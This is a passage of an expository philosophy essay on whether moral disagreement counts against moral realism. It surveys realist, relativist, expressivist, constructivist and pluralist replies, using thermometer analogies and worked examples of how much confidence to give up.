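| Realists cannot point to wide agreement as evidence for their view. | They have other arguments. |
| People who apply "wrong" so differently cannot mean the same thing by it. | Realists have to explain what moral words refer to whether or not people disagree. |
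| People have only those obligations that could motivate them, and their motives differ. | Realists have no reason to accept the claim about motives. |
| People have no method for settling moral disputes. | They have many methods, though none that everyone accepts or finds convincing. |
| Perfectly rational people could disagree about morality. | Only someone who already doubts realism has good reason to assume this. |
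| Nobody could know facts of this kind. | This is a serious problem, but it does not depend on disagreement. |

The argument about ways of life comes from Mackie. Enoch thinks self-interest is an especially good alternative explanation of moral disagreement. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people ought to give away almost all their money to relieve famine. Even if they are right, it is no surprise that hardly anyone agrees. Anyone who did would have to give away most of what they own or think of themselves as a terrible person, which is more than mathematicians usually have at stake in a theorem.

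Self-interest does not explain every dispute, and sometimes both sides seem equally rational. Enoch compares such disputes to a disagreement in arithmetic. Joan and John are clever, careful and sober, but they get different results from the same long calculation. We are sure that one of them made a mistake, even before anyone finds it, because we already believe that the calculation has only one right answer. Suppose that Dan and Dana disagree about whether the state should ban certain drugs, and neither shows any sign of bad reasoning. A realist can likewise infer from the disagreement alone that one of them has made a mistake.

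The comparison is a fair defence of realism against people who assume that nobody is at fault. But we are confident that Joan or John has made a mistake partly because, in our experience, people who recheck a calculation usually find the slip, while people who rethink the footbridge case seldom find one. Enoch grants that an apparently faultless disagreement has some weight for anyone who is still undecided about realism.

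He concludes overall that arguments based on disagreement itself have "almost no weight" against realism. He takes most seriously the challenge of explaining how our moral beliefs could match facts that do not depend on us. This would be difficult even if everyone agreed, although disagreement does rule out some explanations, such as that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them. He also warns that arguments from disagreement may be self-defeating. Philosophers disagree about the nature of morality as persistently as other people disagree about abortion. If persistent disagreement showed that a question had no true answer, the question of whether moral realism is false would have no true answer either.

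None of this makes moral intuitions more trustworthy. Realists explain disagreement by bias, self-interest and poor reasoning, so the more disagreement they explain this way, the more error they have to admit. There might still be moral facts even if nobody could justifiably hold any moral belief, but realism would then have "about zero appeal", as the realist Shafer-Landau concedes (quoted in Horn 2014, *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*). So disagreement may count little against realism, but it counts more against intuitions if realism is true than on most other views.

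### Thermometers in different rooms

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. On the simplest version, someone who calls a thing wrong is reporting that they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says that it is not. On this view, Jane is reporting that she disapproves of it and Eric that he doesn't, so both can be right. G. E. Moore objected that they plainly disagree, whereas the view implies that they only seem to.

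Gilbert Harman and other relativists hold instead that moral judgements are about standards that several people may share. Two people who share the relevant standards can then contradict each other, like thermometers in the same room, while people with different standards are like thermometers in different rooms. The two villages disagree about whether a father may leave all his land to his eldest son, but if each village's judgements are about its own standards, both majorities may be right. Upbringing would still explain the disagreement, but it need not have led anyone to a mistaken judgement.

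Dissent *within* a village is harder for a relativist to account for. If a village's standards are whatever most villagers accept, the 50 people in the larger village who reject the majority's view must be wrong. Likewise, the Grimké sisters would have been wrong to condemn slavery if most of their community accepted it. A relativist can avoid this by saying that a community's standards include general principles, such as fairness, that may condemn what most of its members do. But many communities may share such principles, so it is less clear that any two communities' judgements measure different things, as thermometers in different rooms do.

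Björnsson thinks deep disagreement is itself some evidence that people's moral judgements measure different things, like thermometers in different rooms. People who disagree about what we owe to refugees may agree about all the effects of helping them, but have different ideas of what creates an obligation. For some it might be a person's rights, and for others what people would agree to in a contract. Someone's basic idea of a subject usually indicates what they have in mind, so these people may not all be trying to get the same thing right. He also cites experiments in which people often denied that at least one side in a moral disagreement must be wrong.

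Björnsson recognises that this evidence is limited and calls it defeasible. If two thermometers always differ by about 4 degrees, we cannot tell from the readings alone whether they are in different rooms or one of them has a badly printed scale.

### Moral Twin Earth

One might reply that Ann and Ben are obviously talking about the same thing, because otherwise they would not be disagreeing. In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment that bears on this reply. It adapts one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which its inhabitants call "water", is not H₂O. If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a local says it isn't, they are talking about different liquids and both are right. Once they realise this, they have nothing left to argue about.

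Horgan and Timmons argue against the realist Richard Boyd, who thinks that moral words get their reference much as "water" does. On his theory, "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, so people could disagree widely about what is right while still referring to the same property.

On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" much as we do. They consider what is right when they decide how to act, and they are usually motivated to do what they call right. But suppose our use of the word responds to which acts produce the most happiness, and theirs to which acts comply with certain duties. On Boyd's theory, the two words then refer to different properties. If we said it was right to push the man and they said it wasn't, we could both be correct. Yet it seems we would still disagree with them, and that learning how each community came to use the word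 would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons take this to show that Boyd's theory is mistaken.

Some realists respond that the role of "right" in deciding what to do fixes its reference, so both communities refer to the same property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theory would look contrived if it worked only for moral words. Others accept that the communities use "right" to refer to different properties, and suggest that they are arguing about which property the word *should* refer to. But the two communities might also use "should" to refer to different properties, so the same problem may arise for that word.

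Realists can also concede that the conflict in such cases is between attitudes, since moral beliefs usually come with attitudes. We want the bystander to push the man, they want him to hold back, and he cannot do both. This plausibly explains why people on the two planets would still feel that they disagreed. But if this explanation is correct, a feeling of disagreement cannot show that Ann's and Ben's intuitions measure the same thing, because Ann and Ben also want the bystander to do different things.

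### Thermostats

Expressivists think that moral judgements are more like thermostat settings than thermometer readings. If two thermostats control the same heating system and one is set to 68 degrees and the other to 72, the settings conflict because the room cannot be at both temperatures, but neither setting is an inaccurate measurement of how warm the room is. On this view, when Ann calls it wrong to push the man, she is expressing an attitude against pushing him, or a plan not to, rather than describing a fact.

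Most expressivists today want to preserve the idea that people can be mistaken about morality. Without it, Ben's judgement could hardly be evidence against Ann's. As Horn explains, many of them hold that "it is true that torture is wrong" means no more than "torture is wrong", so anyone who condemns torture can also say that it is true that torture is wrong. On Simon Blackburn's account of self-doubt, when Ann thinks that she might be mistaken, she recognises that her attitude might change if she became better informed, more sympathetic or less biased, and she regards such changes as improvements.

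Allan Gibbard explains in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) how an expressivist can trust another person's judgement. He treats judgements about what to do as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face. Ann can plan what to do if she is ever in the bystander's position, and she disagrees with Ben if he rejects her plan. She can also plan whose judgement to rely on. To consider Ben a good moral judge is, roughly, to plan to give weight to his verdicts when he is calm and well informed and has thought the matter through. When he contradicts her about the footbridge, this plan requires her to think again. Gibbard also thinks that Ann's trust in herself commits her to trusting other people.

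An expressivist can therefore accept the Equal Weight View. But Ann's opinion that Ben is a good judge is another of her settings, so she cannot confirm it by comparing his verdicts with facts independent of everyone's attitudes. Ferguson may plan never to rely on people who despise the weak, which gives him a reason to ignore Gustoff, but Gustoff may just as consistently plan never to rely on people who pity the weak.

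It is also unclear what becoming less confident in a moral judgement means on this view. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgements vary both in how certain people are of them and in how important they think the matter is. Someone may be completely certain that breaking a lunch appointment is slightly wrong, and unsure whether eating meat is gravely wrong. If a moral judgement is a desire or something similar, its strength could represent certainty or importance, but it is hard to see how it could represent both. Disagreement with Ben should make Ann less certain that pushing the man is wrong, without making killing him seem less serious to her.

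### What follows from a person's own values

Constructivists agree with realists that there are moral truths, but think these truths depend on what follows from some practical point of view. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that certain moral requirements follow from the point of view of anyone who acts for reasons. If she is right, anyone who denies these requirements is mistaken, as they would be under realism. Sharon Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything would have most reason to torture them.

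On Street's view, if Ben disagrees with Ann, one of them may have made a mistake about what follows from their own values, or they may have different values. Suppose that each is right 90 per cent of the time about what their own values imply, with independent errors. They will then give different answers 18 per cent of the time if their values agree about pushing the man, and 82 per cent of the time if their values support opposite answers. If Ann initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, she should be 82 per cent confident that their values differ after learning that Ben disagrees with her.

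She should also remain 90 per cent confident that pushing the man is contrary to her own values. Ben's answer is no evidence either way, because he is as likely to have values that support the opposite answer as he is to share hers. If she had been 90 per cent sure that he shared her values, her confidence would fall to about 66 per cent, and if she had been certain of it, to 50 per cent. So on this view, she should be troubled most by disagreement from people who share her values.

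Elga also thought that Ann could largely discount the opinion of a friend with opposing politics, but his reason was that she would expect the friend to be wrong. A constructivist like Street can discount it while accepting that the friend is right about what follows from the friend's own values. This makes disagreement less troubling, but it also means that a slaveholder with perfectly consistent values might have made no mistake. Street can say that our own values still give us reason to oppose him. Many people will feel that this leaves out what made slavery wrong, namely what it did to the slaves.

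### Wright's test

Crispin Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, uses instruments to explain what realism would require. If two cameras photograph the same scene and produce incompatible pictures, one of the cameras was faulty or someone used it incorrectly. If no single key could fit two wax impressions of the same key, someone made a mistake or used bad wax. So if moral judgements represent facts in the way photographs do, every moral disagreement must involve some fault in a person or in how that person reached their view.

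Wright had already turned this idea into a test, called Cognitive Command, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A subject passes if we can know in advance that whenever people disagree about it, vague cases aside, they had different information, they judged in unsuitable conditions, or one of them malfunctioned. Temperature readings seem to pass. If two thermometers disagree about a room, one may be in a draught, someone may have read one of them in bad light, or one may have a cracked tube.

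Wright doubts that ethics passes this test. Confusion, ignorance and prejudice explain many moral disputes, but the realist needs every moral dispute to involve a fault in someone's thinking, including those about mercy killing, the moral status of animals and the value of individual freedom. He also thinks that facts of the kind realists believe in should explain more than people's beliefs about them. The ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. An obligation seems to have effects only through people who recognise it. A realist could reply that injustice can make people poor even if nobody recognises it. But her opponent can say that low wages or stolen land made them poor, and that calling these unjust adds nothing to the explanation.

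It is hard to apply Cognitive Command without already having an opinion about realism. In *Comrades against Quietism*, Wright (1998) quotes Blackburn's doubt that anyone can decide whether moral disagreement involves a cognitive fault without using the considerations that already suggest expressivism. Enoch's realist instead infers a fault from the disagreement itself. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) answers Timothy Williamson's objection that the test can be trivialised. For example, if a false belief counts as a cognitive fault, any disagreement in which two people contradict each other will pass, because one of them must have a false belief.

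The test is therefore informative only if people can find the fault without first deciding who is right, just as they can find a crack in a thermometer without knowing the temperature. In a brute conflict of intuition, the usual faults are absent, so a realist must suppose that one side has some other defect, perhaps in a special ability to recognise moral truths. William Tolhurst thought that realists who rely on such an ability must give a substantial explanation of it. Until they do, brute conflicts are some evidence against realism. The strength of that evidence depends on how many conflicts really are brute.

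Wright suggests that even if ethics fails the test, a moral claim may be true if people could justify it and it would remain justified however much their information and reflection improved. Disagreement with a careful person would still matter, because it might be a sign that one's own opinion would not remain justified, or even that neither opinion would, in which case neither would be true. Wright also thinks that we don't have to tolerate every moral opinion. Ferguson can grant that Gustoff has not misperceived anything and still condemn him for cruelty, which is a moral failing rather than a cognitive one.

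### Disagreement about sushi

Some people find sushi delicious and others find it disgusting, and it is natural to think that neither group has to be mistaken. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which neither person has formed their opinion badly or got the answer wrong. He points out that neither person then has any reason to become less confident. So if conflicts of moral intuition were faultless, the thermometer argument would not apply to them.

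A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose Ann thinks sushi is delicious, Ben denies it, and neither is mistaken. If sushi is delicious, Ben is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption. So sushi is not delicious. But then Ann is mistaken, which also contradicts the assumption.

Wright argues that relativism does not solve the problem. On one version, the truth of "sushi is delicious" depends on the taste of whoever is assessing the claim. Ann then has to judge, by her own taste, that Ben is wrong, and he has to judge, by his, that she is wrong. On another version, the truth of the claim depends on the speaker's taste. Ann and Ben can then both be right, but they no longer disagree, just as someone in New York who says that the weather is hot does not disagree with someone in Scotland who says that it is cool.

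Wright's solution is that in matters of taste, calling an opinion false only registers disagreement. Ann can call Ben's opinion false without implying that he has failed to represent a fact or has broken any rule for forming opinions. If so, the short argument shows only that Ann and Ben cannot consistently say that neither opinion is false, not that either of them is at fault.

Disagreement can cast doubt on a judgement even when both people reasoned well. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends Wright's former view that two people with the same information and standards may disagree without either being at fault, although only one of them is right. According to Davis, Wright gave this up for reasons related to the conciliatory view of peer disagreement. If one of two blameless people is wrong, each has reason to wonder whether she is the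 one. Likewise, if two well-made thermometers read 68 and 72, their owners should doubt both readings, even if no one is to blame.

Disagreement can also matter in questions of taste. Wright imagines Patrick telling his friends on a roller coaster that the ride is terrific fun. When Patrick notices their grey, frozen faces, he retreats to saying that *he* is enjoying it. People also retreat in this way if their reactions keep changing for no clear reason, or if they brushed their teeth just before tasting something. Moral considerations can have the same effect. When the comedian Tommy Cooper slid down the stage curtain during a trick, most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was having a heart attack.

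If moral judgements worked in this way, Ann could not insist that pushing is wrong in the footbridge case, because visitors to the trolley website split almost evenly, just as Patrick could not insist that the ride was fun if half the passengers felt sick. She could say only that she is against it. But people seldom weaken their moral claims like this when others disagree. Someone who condemns torture and finds herself among people who approve of it does not usually switch to saying that she just doesn't care for it. This suggests that people mean to claim more when they call something wrong than when they call something fun, though it does not show that anything makes such claims true.

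### Several values and no exact weights

Some weather stations combine temperature and humidity into a single index of how uncomfortable the day will feel. Two stations can measure the same temperature and humidity but publish different figures because they use different formulas. Neither has a faulty instrument, and there may be no single correct formula. Both formulas will still give a hot, damp day a worse figure than a mild, dry one.

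Isaiah Berlin and other value pluralists think there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, and no common unit for measuring them. Ann and Ben, for instance, agreed about the reasons for and against pushing the man, but Ann thought killing him was as bad as letting eight people die, while Ben thought it was as bad as letting three die. If one exact figure is correct, at least one of them is wrong. But perhaps any figure from two to ten is as good as any other in that range. Pushing the man to save five people would then be neither definitely wrong nor definitely permissible.

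An indefinite answer would differ from an exact tie. If the reasons for and against pushing were perfectly balanced with five people on the track, a sixth person would tip the balance in favour of pushing. If the answer still seems indefinite with six, the reasons were not perfectly balanced with five. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used small improvements like this to argue that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor exactly as good.

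The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several realists accept that some moral questions have no definite answer, and that some of them attribute this to values that have no common measure. Enoch doubts that this helps them much. If the footbridge case has no definite answer, then Ann, who thinks pushing is definitely wrong, and Ben, who thinks it is definitely permissible, are both mistaken, and the realist has two mistakes to explain instead of one. If most serious moral disputes were like this, few definite moral truths would be left. One would also expect thoughtful people to notice that a question had no definite answer and stop arguing about it so confidently.

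These are good reasons not to explain every moral dispute in this way, but the mistakes involved would be less damaging to intuitions than they seem. Ann and Ben would both have recognised the reasons correctly, and their only mistake would be thinking that those reasons settled the question. Their disagreement should then make each of them more confident that there is no definite answer. This differs from moving to a credence of 0.5, which is appropriate for someone who thinks there is a right answer but doesn't know it. Averaging their figures for how bad it is to kill the man would not help either, since 5.5 would be no more correct than 3 or 8.

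### When the theories themselves are in dispute

How much Ann should learn from Ben's opinion depends on which of these theories is correct, and she may not know. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that pushing the man is wrong, and that Ben, whom she considers just as reliable, disagrees. She thinks realism and Street's constructivism are equally likely. If realism is true, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If constructivism is true, and Ben's values have an even chance of supporting the opposite answer, she should stay at 90 per cent. She might average these figures and settle on 70 per cent.

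But the disagreement is also evidence about the two theories. If she and Ben are each right 90 per cent of the time, they will disagree 18 per cent of the time if realism is true and 50 per cent of the time if constructivism is. So after they disagree, she should be about 74 per cent confident of constructivism, which raises her confidence that pushing is wrong to about 79 per cent.

A realist would object that Ann probably already knew that people are evenly divided over the footbridge, so one more disagreement is no surprise on either theory and does not favour constructivism. But the realist would then have to admit that only about half of people are right about this case, so Ann would need some special reason to have been 90 per cent confident.

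The calculation also treats "wrong" as if it meant the same thing on both theories. If constructivism is true, Ann's 90 per cent is her confidence that pushing the man goes against her own values, which is not what a realist means by calling it wrong. She can still use the combined figure to decide whether to push him, as long as she would want to avoid pushing him in either case. The figure would be less useful for deciding whether Ben has made a mistake.

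Ann also has difficulty knowing how likely each theory is. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. If she considers these philosophers at least as reliable as herself, the Equal Weight View applies to this disagreement too. She cannot easily avoid it by saying that both sides may be right, because even people who think moral truth is relative usually think realists are mistaken. So if Ann stays confident about the footbridge because she is sure Ben is reading a thermometer in another room, she is relying on a theory that many of her peers reject.
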